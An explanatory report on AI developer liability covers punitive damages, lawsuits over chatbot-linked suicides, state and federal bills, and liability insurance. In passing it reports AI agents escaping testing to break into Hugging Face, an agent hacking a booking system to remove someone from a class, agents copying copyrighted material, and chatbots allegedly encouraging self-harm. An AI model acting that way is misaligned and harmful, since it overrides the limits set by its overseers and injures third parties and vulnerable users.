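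Suppose a fault in a model has a 10% chance each year of causing a $10 million accident, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The catastrophe's expected cost is $100 million a year, but a developer worth $2 billion counts only $200,000 of that, because it can't lose more than it has. If a court would add $1 billion in punitive damages to compensation for the smaller accident, the developer's expected costs rise by $100 million a year (10% of $1 billion). That gives it the right incentive to fix the fault, and it could pay the damages.

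The break-in at Hugging Face shows why someone might want the rule Weil proposes. Ordinary compensation for the break-in would be small, but under Weil's rule a court could also consider the far greater damage that Amodei fears from more capable agents with similar faults.

Weil would limit punitive damages to cases where the most cost-effective way to prevent the harm that occurred would also reduce the risk of a much larger one. Bad tax advice from a chatbot probably wouldn't qualify, but a break-in at another company by an agent that escaped from a test might, because better containment could prevent both that break-in and a much worse one.

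A developer could respond to liability by preventing small accidents without fixing the underlying danger. It might, for example, train a model to avoid the kinds of break-in that people notice. The public would then lose the warnings that small accidents provide, and the risk of catastrophe might not fall at all. Weil accepts that this could happen, and wants the damages formula to give heavy weight to how closely the smaller harm is correlated with the catastrophic risk, so that developers pay most where preventing the smaller harm would also make catastrophe less likely.

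That makes the court's job harder, because it has to estimate the probability of a disaster that has never happened. If experts disagree by a factor of ten about the catastrophe in the example, the punitive damages could be $1 billion or $10 billion. Under Weil's proposal, courts would have to estimate the most uncertain risk, even though strict liability otherwise spares them from estimating risks. Larger damages also give developers more reason to hide small accidents. And if the first serious accident is the catastrophe, the court never gets a chance to award punitive damages.

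Current American law is a further obstacle because it greatly limits punitive damages, as Weil acknowledges in his post *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. In 2003, the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional, and the award in the example is 100 times the compensation. Weil says most objections to his proposals come from people who doubt that AI could cause a catastrophe or that the proposals are politically realistic. Even someone with neither doubt would face the problem of estimating the risk.

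### Harm that never leads to a successful claim

Victims may not be able to prove what an AI system did. Tran (2026) argues in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* that AI systems are opaque, adapt over time and involve many companies, so it is hard to show negligence or trace a harm to its cause. The companies also have much better access to the evidence than victims do. Some European reforms and academic proposals would therefore make it easier for victims to prove their case, or presume that an AI system was defective unless the company showed otherwise.

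Liability is also less certain across borders. Tran gives the example of a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an American developer's model. A patient who receives dangerous advice may be able to sue the local company, but the American developer's responsibility is unsettled. Tran also describes an Australian mayor who considered suing over ChatGPT's false claim that he was involved in a bribery scandal. Although there was only one victim and he was identifiable, it was unclear which country's courts and laws applied, and his claim did not proceed.

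When someone uses an AI system to commit a crime, the developer can argue that the criminal is responsible. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss a suit alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. The company argues that it had no way of knowing the shooter's plans and no duty to give a warning that might have stopped him, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

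That defence is weaker if the company knew about the danger. In suits over a different shooting, plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's leaders overruled a recommendation to notify Canadian police about a user, and that he opened another account after they closed his. Edelson PC (2026), the plaintiffs' law firm, says OpenAI has acknowledged that it did not alert the police and that Sam Altman has apologised.

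Kierans and colleagues suggest basing developers' liability for crimes that involve their models on the rule for nuclear power, where operators are liable for harm that third parties cause if the operators' security was inadequate. This is a middle position between making developers pay for every such crime, including many they could not have foreseen, and never making them pay, which would remove liability as a reason to look for dangerous users.

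Liability also gives developers a weaker incentive to prevent harm that arrives late. Suppose the safeguard would prevent $50 million of expected damages 15 years from now. A developer that discounts future costs at 10% a year values that saving at about $12 million today, so it doesn't buy the safeguard. At 3%, the saving is worth about $32 million, which makes the safeguard worth buying. By the time the harm occurs, the executives who made the decision may have left, and the company may no longer exist. In the most extreme case, an AI catastrophe could destroy the courts or kill the people who would have sued.

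### Developer or deployer

AI agents make it harder to decide whom to sue, because a developer trains the model, a deployer chooses what it can access, and a user gives it a task. Eastland (2026), in *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, found few legal precedents on who pays for harm by rogue agents or how careful developers have to be. The main American hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acts on its own. Stanciuc reports Weil's warning that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human, "and yet no one could be liable under current law".

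*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) illustrates this with a user who asks an agent for a report on market trends. The agent creates several other agents, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. Nobody can sue the agents, because they are not legal persons. The user can say that the request was lawful, and the developer can say that it made a general-purpose tool with many legitimate uses.

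The paper proposes that courts examine how the system behaved and then trace that behaviour to the people who shaped it. Courts would use the system's pursuit of goals in place of evidence of intent, its ability to predict consequences in place of foresight, and its safety design as a measure of care. This could help a court divide blame among several companies. But experts would still have to reconstruct how the system worked, and the developer would usually know the most about that.

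Uncertainty about blame affects incentives before anyone goes to court. In the running example, a developer that expects to pay half the damages would buy the safeguard, but one that expects to pay a third would not. The deployer might also skip its own precautions, hoping the developer will pay. A court could avoid this by making each company liable for the whole loss and letting them divide the bill afterwards, but a careless company might then leave a richer, more careful one to pay.

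Courts would have less difficulty deciding which company to examine for the break-ins that AI agents committed during testing in 2026, because no customer had deployed the agents and the developers had designed or commissioned the tests. Courts might still disagree about whether the developers were careless or broke any law.

### Whether lawsuits already change conduct

Lawsuits over chatbots and self-harm provide some evidence on whether liability changes what AI companies do. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in federal court in Florida. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide that February after months of conversations with its chatbots. Garcia alleged that the conversations were sexually explicit and that a chatbot appeared to normalise or encourage his suicidal thoughts, according to ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits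 over user suicides*.

Character.AI argued that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, barred all such claims, as Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* reports. A federal judge rejected that defence at an early stage in May 2025. *Character AI Wrongful Death* describes the decision as a landmark ruling that AI is a "product", but the judge was deciding whether the case could continue, and did not find that the chatbot was defective or had caused the boy's death.

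In August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, who had talked with ChatGPT for months. The next month, OpenAI said it would introduce parental controls and alert parents if a child was in acute distress. In November, it denied responsibility for Adam's death. *Lawyer files wave of lawsuits against AI chatbot makers over teen deaths* (2026) reports that the company argued ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. OpenAI also said its safety features became less effective in longer conversations.

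Seven more suits against OpenAI followed on 6 November 2025, according to Tech Justice Law, which represents the plaintiffs. Some came from families of people who had died by suicide, and others from people who said ChatGPT had caused their delusions. Later that month, Character.AI stopped letting users under 18 have open-ended conversations with its chatbots.

The lawsuits probably hastened these changes, because both companies acted on risks that the complaints described. But the companies were also under pressure from bad publicity and government. The Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025, and California passed a law on them in October. These pressures make it hard to tell how much the companies would have changed without the lawsuits. Both also made the changes after children had died, whereas the deterrence argument predicts that a developer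 will act before harm occurs.

Courts have not yet made clear how much developers would have to pay for the harm. Garcia and the plaintiffs in four related cases reached settlements in principle with Character.AI and Google in January 2026, according to OpenClassActions' *Character.AI & Google Settle Teen Chatbot Harm Lawsuits* (2026). The terms are confidential and the companies did not admit liability, so other developers can't easily use the settlements to estimate what a similar death would cost them.

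MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports that in February 2026 a California judge agreed to coordinate 12 cases against OpenAI and paused them until a trial judge was assigned. By mid-October, plaintiffs' lawyers had filed four more suits, which they expected to be added to the group.

A court can act faster by issuing an order than by awarding damages. In April 2026, a woman sued OpenAI because she feared that her ex-boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. OpenAI said it had suspended his account the day before. Within days, a judge ordered the company to keep the account blocked and hand over his chat logs, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*.

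The chatbot suits are also easier to bring than many other AI claims, because the victims are known, the companies can afford to pay, and there is usually a written record of what the chatbot said. They are therefore weak evidence of whether liability would prevent a cyberattack on third parties, where investigators might struggle to identify the model responsible.

State governments have begun to bring broader claims. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The eight states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims that its products were safe. OpenAI could lower its risk of such lawsuits by making its products safer, but also by saying less about their safety. Iowa's complaint includes a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, so the case may show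 whether existing law covers risks that a developer creates before it sells anything.

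## What the leading AI companies have said about liability

Frontier developers have stated their views on liability mainly in response to specific bills. Those views have changed a good deal since 2024, and OpenAI and Anthropic have sometimes taken opposite sides.

### California's SB 1047

California State Senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill (SB) 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 computing operations. In its final form, the bill required developers to take reasonable care to avoid "critical harms", such as a biological attack with mass casualties or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million in damage. Developers also had to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down and hire an auditor every year.

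The state attorney general could sue a developer for breaking these rules, but generally could collect penalties only if the violation had caused harm or created an imminent threat to public safety. The penalty for a first violation was at most 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or $10 million if that computing cost $100 million. The attorney general could also seek damages, which would matter far more than the penalty after a large accident.

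The bill would have voided contract terms that shifted a developer's liability onto its customers, and required courts to look past corporate structures that a company had set up to escape liability. It did not give victims a new right to sue, so they would still have relied on ordinary tort law.

OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047 in an August 2024 letter, objecting to a state law on frontier AI rather than to liability for harm. It argued that the federal government should regulate frontier AI, and that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state.

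Google and Meta objected too. Meta was especially concerned about open models, which anyone can download and modify, because the bill could make a developer responsible for what others did with its model. The final version partly addressed this complaint by making anyone who spent at least $10 million on further training responsible for the modified model. But removing an open model's safeguards can cost far less than $10 million, and the original developer would then have remained responsible. Meta had more at stake than OpenAI because it was releasing its best models openly.

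Anthropic, by contrast, told legislators in July 2024 that it would support the bill if they amended it. It objected to officials enforcing safety rules before any harm had occurred, because companies were still working out which precautions were best. It proposed that each developer write its own safety plan, and that the state hold the developer responsible if a catastrophe happened and the plan had been inadequate. This proposal is close to the economic case for liability and has the same weakness when a catastrophe costs more than the developer could pay.

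Legislators adopted some of these proposals in August, dropping a planned regulatory body and narrowing the attorney general's power to sue before harm occurred. Amodei then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", though he said he was not certain. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He argued that the bill singled out the largest models even when they weren't used in risky settings, and could miss smaller models that were just as dangerous.

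A year later, California passed a narrower law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reported that legislators had traded away safety and liability provisions and that technology industry lobbying had weakened the law.

Anthropic helped pass SB 53. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explains that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form AI's risks would take, so detailed rules might have created pointless work and missed the real dangers. Anthropic therefore asked for transparency first, hoping that developers' disclosures would help legislators write better rules later.

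In August 2026, the month after its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed, according to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026).

### The Illinois dispute of 2026

In February 2026, Senator Bill Cunningham, an Illinois Democrat, introduced SB 3444, which would have protected developers from lawsuits over the largest accidents. PPC Land (2026) describes its terms in detail. The bill applied to any model that took more than 10^26 operations or more than $100 million of computing to train, which probably included models from OpenAI, Google, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. A developer would not be liable for a "critical harm" if it met two conditions:

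- it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly
- it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report before releasing the model

A critical harm meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage. The harm had to involve either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. Developers could also comply by accepting the European Union's safety rules for general-purpose models, or by letting a federal agency test their models. The law would have stopped applying if the federal government adopted overlapping rules.

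In the running example, the $20 million safeguard is well worth buying if a negligent developer would have to pay the full $10 billion after an accident. But if SB 3444 covered the accident, the developer could publish an honest protocol that left the safeguard out, and would owe nothing unless a court found it reckless. It would still lose business worth a tenth of the damage, which makes the safeguard worth only $5 million a year to it. The bill's threshold would also have meant that a negligent developer owed $900 million for an accident that did $900 million of damage, but nothing for one that did $1.1 billion.

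The exception for recklessness could have weakened incentives further, because recklessness usually means going ahead despite knowing about a serious risk. Executives might therefore lose the protection if they overruled a written warning but keep it if they never looked for the danger.

OpenAI backed the bill publicly in April. Caitlin Niedermeyer of its Global Affairs team testified that federal regulation was needed to avoid "a patchwork of inconsistent state requirements", and that state laws could help if they moved towards a federal system. A spokesperson said the company supported approaches like this because they reduced the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology. Avoiding a patchwork is a reason for uniform rules, but uniform rules don't require a liability shield. The claim about reducing harm depends on the published protocols making developers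 safer, and the bill didn't require anyone outside the company to check them.

Anthropic opposed SB 3444. Cesar Fernandez, its head of state and local government relations, called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability" in a statement to Fortune (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*). This exaggerated the bill's effect, because smaller accidents would have remained subject to ordinary law. But Anthropic was arguing against its immediate financial interest, since the bill's liability shield would probably have covered its models too.

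Legal scholars were also critical. Anat Lior of Drexel University told Munis that intent or recklessness is not the usual standard for companies engaged in highly dangerous activities, and that intent would be very hard to prove in cases involving AI. Weil, who has worked with legislators in New York and Rhode Island on bills to increase developers' liability, called the approach "pretty indefensible".

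A policy director at the Secure AI Project, which opposed the bill, said 90% of the people it polled in Illinois were against exempting AI companies from liability. Poll answers depend heavily on wording, and "exempt" makes the policy sound broader than it was. The bill's prospects were poor in any case, and Cunningham himself said it was "highly unlikely" that the final version would include sweeping relief for developers.

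Anthropic instead supported another Illinois bill, SB 3261. That bill would have required developers to publish plans for public safety and child protection, and set up a system for reporting incidents that could kill or seriously injure at least 50 people. It would also have made developers liable if a model caused a child severe emotional distress, injury or death. This liability would probably have cost Anthropic less than OpenAI, because Anthropic requires users of its chatbot to be adults and sells mainly to businesses, while OpenAI was already facing lawsuits over the deaths of teenagers.

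Both companies then endorsed a third bill, SB 315, before it passed the legislature in May, according to Zimmermann (*Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*, 2026). The bill requires independent auditors to review frontier developers' safety practices every year (Edinger, *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. Dougherty describes it as modelled on similar bills in California and New York (*Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026).

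The Illinois dispute over liability ended with both companies supporting a different kind of law, SB 315, which regulates directly through audits. OpenAI had only recently supported a bill under which nobody would have audited its safety protocol. But it had left open the possibility of a change in April, when it told Politico that it would work with Illinois on a framework with penalties similar to those in California and New York.

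In September, OpenAI negotiated over another California law, this one on chatbots. It is known as Adam's Law, named for a teenager who died by suicide after consulting ChatGPT. Forlini (2026) treats the negotiation as evidence that the company had changed its approach to state regulation, in *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift*.

### Anthropic's framework and its leaked bill

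By June 2026, Anthropic no longer thought transparency was enough. Amodei compared frontier models to aircraft and argued that the government should be able to block a model that failed independent safety tests. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposed required testing for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The requirements would apply only to developers above certain size thresholds.

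Anthropic also wanted existing liability to continue. It wrote that compliance with a federal regime "should not itself confer immunity, a safe harbor, or a presumption against liability". If the developer in the running example passed every required test and its model then caused an accident, victims could still sue. The court would not have to assume the developer had been careful, though the developer could presumably use its test results as evidence.

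The main financial incentive in Anthropic's framework is penalties for developers that skip evaluations, fail to publish a safety framework or don't report incidents. These penalties would increase with repeated violations and with a company's worldwide revenue. The framework does not propose strict liability or compulsory insurance, so Anthropic's position is best described as direct regulation on top of existing liability law.

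On 16 October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating confidentially in Congress. An Anthropic spokesperson confirmed the draft and said it represented the framework's proposals, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The table shows several points on which the draft and the framework differ. Its account of the draft comes from the Bot Mutiny article and Hashim's *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026).

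| | June framework | October draft |
|---|---|---|
| **State laws** | Congress should override them only if it enacts a rigorous federal regime, and then only narrowly | Would override frontier AI laws such as California's SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315, but not child safety laws |
| **State courts** | Federal law should not displace state claims outside narrow functions such as model testing | Could not suspend a model because of catastrophic risk |
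| **Evaluators** | Government should set standards, explore licensing and help to fund evaluators independently | Evaluators would certify themselves, and developers could pay them |
| **Blocking a model** | Several options, including an agency that could prohibit deployment | The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court |

The draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion of damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The running example's 1% annual chance of a $10 billion accident might not count as imminent. The court would also have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, pointed out that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

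The restriction on state courts applies to orders that suspend a model, not to awards of damages. Hashim does not accuse Anthropic of seeking immunity from damages, so the draft differed from SB 3444 in that respect. But suspension orders matter most when the possible damage is more than a developer could pay, because a court can stop the danger before anyone is hurt. Calvin argued that the draft would probably make such an order harder to get than under current law. If he is right, the draft conflicted with the spirit of the June framework even if it left every claim for compensation intact.

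Anthropic's critics saw the draft as self-interested. Zvi Mowshowitz, whom Hashim quotes, wrote that the company was more worried about the government enforcing rules against Anthropic than about the government's ability to enforce them against everyone. Anthropic had some reason to worry, since the administration had already used export controls against its models. Hashim thinks this experience explains the draft but doesn't excuse it. He also says the draft has good security provisions and covers risks from automated AI research.

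Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, responded that the text translated the framework for a few congressional offices and did not include everything the company wanted, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said the wording on state law was "not precise enough" and that Anthropic would revise it. On 7 December, Amodei said that he had not read the text himself and that his staff had gone beyond their intended task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). The draft is therefore better evidence of what Anthropic's lobbyists were offering Congress than of what the company says it wants, which the framework sets out.

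### The administration's turn to liability

In March 2026, the White House asked Congress to stop states from penalising developers for other people's unlawful use of their models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* points out that this did not settle when a developer's own design choices make it responsible for what a user does. By September, senior figures in and around the administration were calling liability the best way to make AI safe.

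Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the House Financial Services Committee on 15 September that developers would be careful if they had to answer for what they built. He urged Congress not to give them "a blank check on liability", according to Bracken (2026), in *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*. A week later he said that OpenAI's management was responsible for the Hugging Face break-in. That is consistent with the White House's position in March, because no outside criminal had directed OpenAI's agents. The change was mainly in emphasis, from protecting developers to holding them responsible.

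The investors David Sacks and Joe Lonsdale went further and used liability as an argument against new regulation. Sacks shared an interview in which Lonsdale said that companies should pay for the damage they cause and criticised proposals to regulate them. Sacks told CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic", and the outlet's headline, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026), summarised his view.

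Eastland reports that Bessent and Sacks believe existing liability laws would work better than new rules. Although it uses the language of incentives, this is a free-market position because developers' liability would stay the same.

### What the laboratories had asked for

Bessent told the committee that a liability exemption "is what they are asking for". But Amodei's September essay had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for certain conversations about safety. That waiver wouldn't protect developers from a lawsuit by a company that one of their models had hacked.

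The similar wording may have caused some of the confusion. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption from "antitrust liability". Earlier in the year, senators had also sought a narrow antitrust exemption in the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

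Bessent's accusation was closer to the truth for OpenAI than for Anthropic. OpenAI had supported the Illinois shield five months earlier, though it had since endorsed a bill based on audits. Anthropic had opposed the shield and rejected immunity in its framework. The September request was for antitrust relief, but Bessent treated it as a request for protection from accident claims and refused that protection, which the companies were not publicly seeking at the time.

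The antitrust request still warranted suspicion. The administration called it "moat-digging", meaning that the leading companies wanted to keep competitors out. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted that companies were sincere in asking for more safety regulation while also seeking permission to agree on limits, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The two requests are compatible if developers are racing, because an agreement would let each slow down without losing customers to the others. But it could also let them avoid competing on price or quality, so the wording of any exemption would matter a lot.

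Senator Josh Hawley distinguished the two kinds of protection more clearly than Bessent did. He objected to an antitrust exemption, calling it a "reward" for companies whose bots were causing harm, and said Congress should make the companies liable instead.

### Whether existing law is enough

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus agreed with Sacks and Lonsdale that AI companies should pay for the harm they cause, but said this was not an argument against regulation. He noted that aviation has, and needs, both liability and regulation. Karen Kornbluh, a former White House technology official, added that cars, drugs and financial services also have government standards, compliance checks and accident investigations as well as liability. Marcus also suggested that investors such as Sacks might be trying to protect their investments.

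The investor Mark Cuban told Sacks that relying on liability assumes that Congress can pass new laws for AI or that courts can work out how to apply the old ones. He asked, "Who do you trust to do this the right way?"

Hawley had raised the same issue with Sam Altman at a Senate hearing in May 2023, asking why Congress shouldn't simply let people sue AI companies. Altman thought existing laws already allowed this, but agreed that clearer laws would be good. Marcus, who was also testifying, said those laws predated AI and that lawsuits could take a decade or more. Hawley replied that the threat of a lawsuit was powerful in itself.

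Altman was right that people can sue, and many have since done so, but they may not win. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group that has drafted a model liability bill, says that developers argue state product liability laws do not apply to them. The group has an interest in making the gap in the law look large, but courts are unsure whether an AI model counts as a product.

Legal experts who spoke to Axios were divided on how much this matters. Ryan Calo of the University of Washington thinks courts are unlikely to impose strict liability under current law if they see AI as socially useful. Victims would then have to prove negligence, which is difficult while the industry has few settled safety practices. Calo still expects negligence law to push companies towards better testing, as it has in computer security. Lior thinks courts can often infer fault without understanding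 how a model works. If a self-driving car runs a red light, for instance, a court may not need to examine its software.

Some harms fit that approach better than others. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes an Australian who asked his AI agent to get him into a full fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else from the class. A court could easily infer that something had gone wrong, but it would still have to decide who should pay.

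Ryan Clarkson, whose law firm has brought several suits against AI companies, says that existing consumer protection and product liability law can do much to manage AI risk while Congress is deadlocked. His firm profits from those suits, but recent court decisions give him some support. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* argues that American courts were already extending traditional tort law to generative AI in 2025.

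Liability may also discourage developers from investigating their own models, because a developer that finds a danger may create evidence that a plaintiff can later use against it. Ramakrishnan (2026), writing in the Yale Journal on Regulation, calls liability alone "not only inadequate but in certain respects perverse", given how heavily society relies on developers to discover the risks. Requiring developers to test their models, regardless of what they hope to find, would reduce this problem. Ramakrishnan recommends giving government institutions or neutral experts the power to check that developers investigate properly.

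### The European Union's two directives

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive, one of two liability laws the European Union has recently considered. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems, and in some cases presume that a company's fault had caused the harm. Industry groups argued that the directive would duplicate other European laws and add uncertainty. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it planned to withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Axel Voss, who led the European Parliament's work on the directive, argued that large technology companies would benefit most from its withdrawal.

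The revised Product Liability Directive remains in place and imposes strict liability for products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A victim still has to show that an AI product was defective and caused harm. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. Only individuals can claim, so the directive would not help a business hacked by an AI agent.

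### Where the proposals in Congress stand

Congress has not enacted a general law on AI developers' liability. The AI LEAD Act, a September 2025 bill, would let people sue developers for defective AI products under federal law. Victims would have four years to sue from when they discovered, or should have discovered, the harm and its cause, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. That would help people whose injuries take time to appear, or who only later learn that an AI system was involved.

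The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee soon after its introduction. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* summarises the industry's objections: the bill could stifle innovation, unclear liability could deter start-ups, and existing laws already offer some protection. The bill's supporters reply that companies can currently avoid responsibility.

In December 2025, President Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with his policy of minimal regulation. A successful challenge could leave victims with fewer options unless Congress replaced the law. This is one reason the dispute over whether federal law should override state law matters for liability, even when a bill doesn't mention damages.

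According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a broader bill that would override state AI laws, let the government block unsafe models and give developers a duty to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. As of September, the senators had not published a text and still disagreed about who should run the safety tests. A duty of care could make developers much easier to sue, but it would be closer to direct regulation if only the government could enforce it.

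The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would require independent evaluators to assess frontier developers and would override some state laws. Trahan's separate draft would impose strict liability, while the bill from Hawley and Chris Murphy concerns developers that fail to restrict their models' hacking abilities. Supporters will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

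## How insurance could reward safer developers, and why that is disputed

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites estimates that liability insurers make about 90% of all payments to tort victims. If Congress made AI developers liable for more harm, many would probably buy more insurance. Insurers would then help decide whether careless developers pay more than careful ones, and how much more.

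### What an insurer can do

An insurer has the most influence before it sells a policy, because it can inspect the company and refuse cover until the company fixes any problems. Cyber insurers, which cover losses from hacking and data theft, often require multi-factor authentication, a login that needs a second proof of identity as well as a password. An AI insurer could similarly require protection against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that a model reads. It could also have specialists attack the model to find its faults. Trout (2026) points out in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that such tests are cheap to run on an AI system but not on a nuclear power plant.

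The policy itself can contain further incentives. Risk-based pricing gives a safer developer a lower premium. A deductible makes the developer pay the first part of any loss. If the policy excludes damage by agents that escape from a test, a developer that could afford to pay for that damage has a strong reason to prevent escapes, but the insurer no longer has a reason to check that it does.

After selling the policy, the insurer can monitor the customer. Some American car insurers offer possible discounts to drivers who let them record how they drive. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites a study which found that safer drivers were more likely to agree to this, and that they then became 30% safer. After an accident, the insurer can investigate and refuse to pay a customer that broke the policy's terms.

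Insurers also have tools that work across a whole industry. A single developer may never have a serious accident, but an insurer with many customers can compare their claims and learn which precautions help. Insurers can also pay for research. American car insurers developed crash tests long before the federal safety regulator did. They also lobbied for compulsory airbags.

Insurers have reason to reduce risks even though those risks create demand for insurance. Once an insurer has sold a policy, it keeps the money from every claim it prevents, and safer customers let it charge less than its rivals. Research is a less attractive investment, because once it makes customers safer, a rival can offer them cheap policies too. The paper calls cooperation like that of the car insurers "the exception, not the rule".

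### The premium in the running example

Suppose the developer in the running example is liable for the whole $10 billion and buys full cover. The insurer expects to pay out, on average, $100 million a year without the safeguard and $50 million a year with it. Ignoring overheads and profit, an insurer that can tell whether the developer has the safeguard will set its premiums at those amounts. The safeguard costs $20 million, so the developer buys it and is $30 million a year better off.

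The table shows what happens if the insurer passes on only some of the saving, or none.

| How the insurer sets the premium | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard | Saving | Does the developer buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurately | $100 million | $50 million | $50 million | Yes |
| With half the accurate discount | $100 million | $75 million | $25 million | Yes |
| With a quarter of the accurate discount | $100 million | $87.5 million | $12.5 million | No |
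| By revenue alone | $100 million | $100 million | Nothing | No |

The insurer therefore has to pass on more than 40% of the reduction in risk through a lower premium. If it bases the premium on revenue alone, insurance makes the developer less careful, because an uninsured developer that could pay for the accident would have bought the safeguard.

A deductible could restore the incentive, but it would have to be more than $4 billion, so the developer would pay much of the loss itself. Alternatively, the insurer could refuse to cover any developer without the safeguard. This works even if the premium is the same for everyone, but the insurer, like a regulator, would have to know that the safeguard exists and is worth its price.

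### Why developers might not buy cover

A developer worth $2 billion has little reason to buy full cover because it can't lose more than $2 billion. Going without both insurance and the safeguard costs it an average of $20 million a year. Full cover would cost $100 million, or $70 million in total if it also paid for the safeguard. Weil argues that this is why the market is unlikely to insure the largest potential accidents unless the law requires it.

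Overconfident developers will also see insurance as a bad deal. If executives think an accident is a tenth as likely as it is, a fair premium will look ten times too high. The developers that would gain most from an insurer's estimate of their risk are therefore among the least likely to buy insurance.

The largest companies can insure themselves through a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent. Trout notes that Google and Microsoft already do this. Liability still gives the parent a reason to be careful, since it ultimately pays, but a captive is unlikely to challenge its parent's view of its own safety.

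Insurance also depends on liability. A California working group suggested in a draft report that insurance could make AI companies take account of the harm they cause others. Weil and Arnold replied in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (April 2025) that companies have no reason to insure against harm they won't have to pay for. If the developer in the running example expects to owe only a tenth of the damage, an accurate premium is $10 million, and the safeguard reduces it by $5 million.

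Weil and Arnold add that compulsory insurance doesn't solve this problem. A law can force a developer to buy a policy, but the insurer will still charge only for claims it expects to pay. The liability shield that Illinois considered in 2026 would therefore also have weakened insurance as an incentive. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would strengthen that incentive by making it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to Wu (2026) in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.

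### The case for compulsory insurance

Weil wants Congress to require frontier developers to carry liability insurance, as nearly every American state requires car owners to do, and suggests adding the requirement to the FRONTIER Act. If the $2 billion developer had to buy full cover, the safeguard would save it $50 million a year in premiums, so the developer would buy it.

Under Weil's plan, the government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay, but leave insurers to judge whether a model was safe. They would use evidence available before any accident, such as the computing used to train the model, its safety test results and how widely people use it. They would charge more where the evidence was unclear, so a developer could reduce its premium by making its models easier to assess. Policies would last a year, and the insurer would reassess the developer after a major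 change, such as a new frontier training run.

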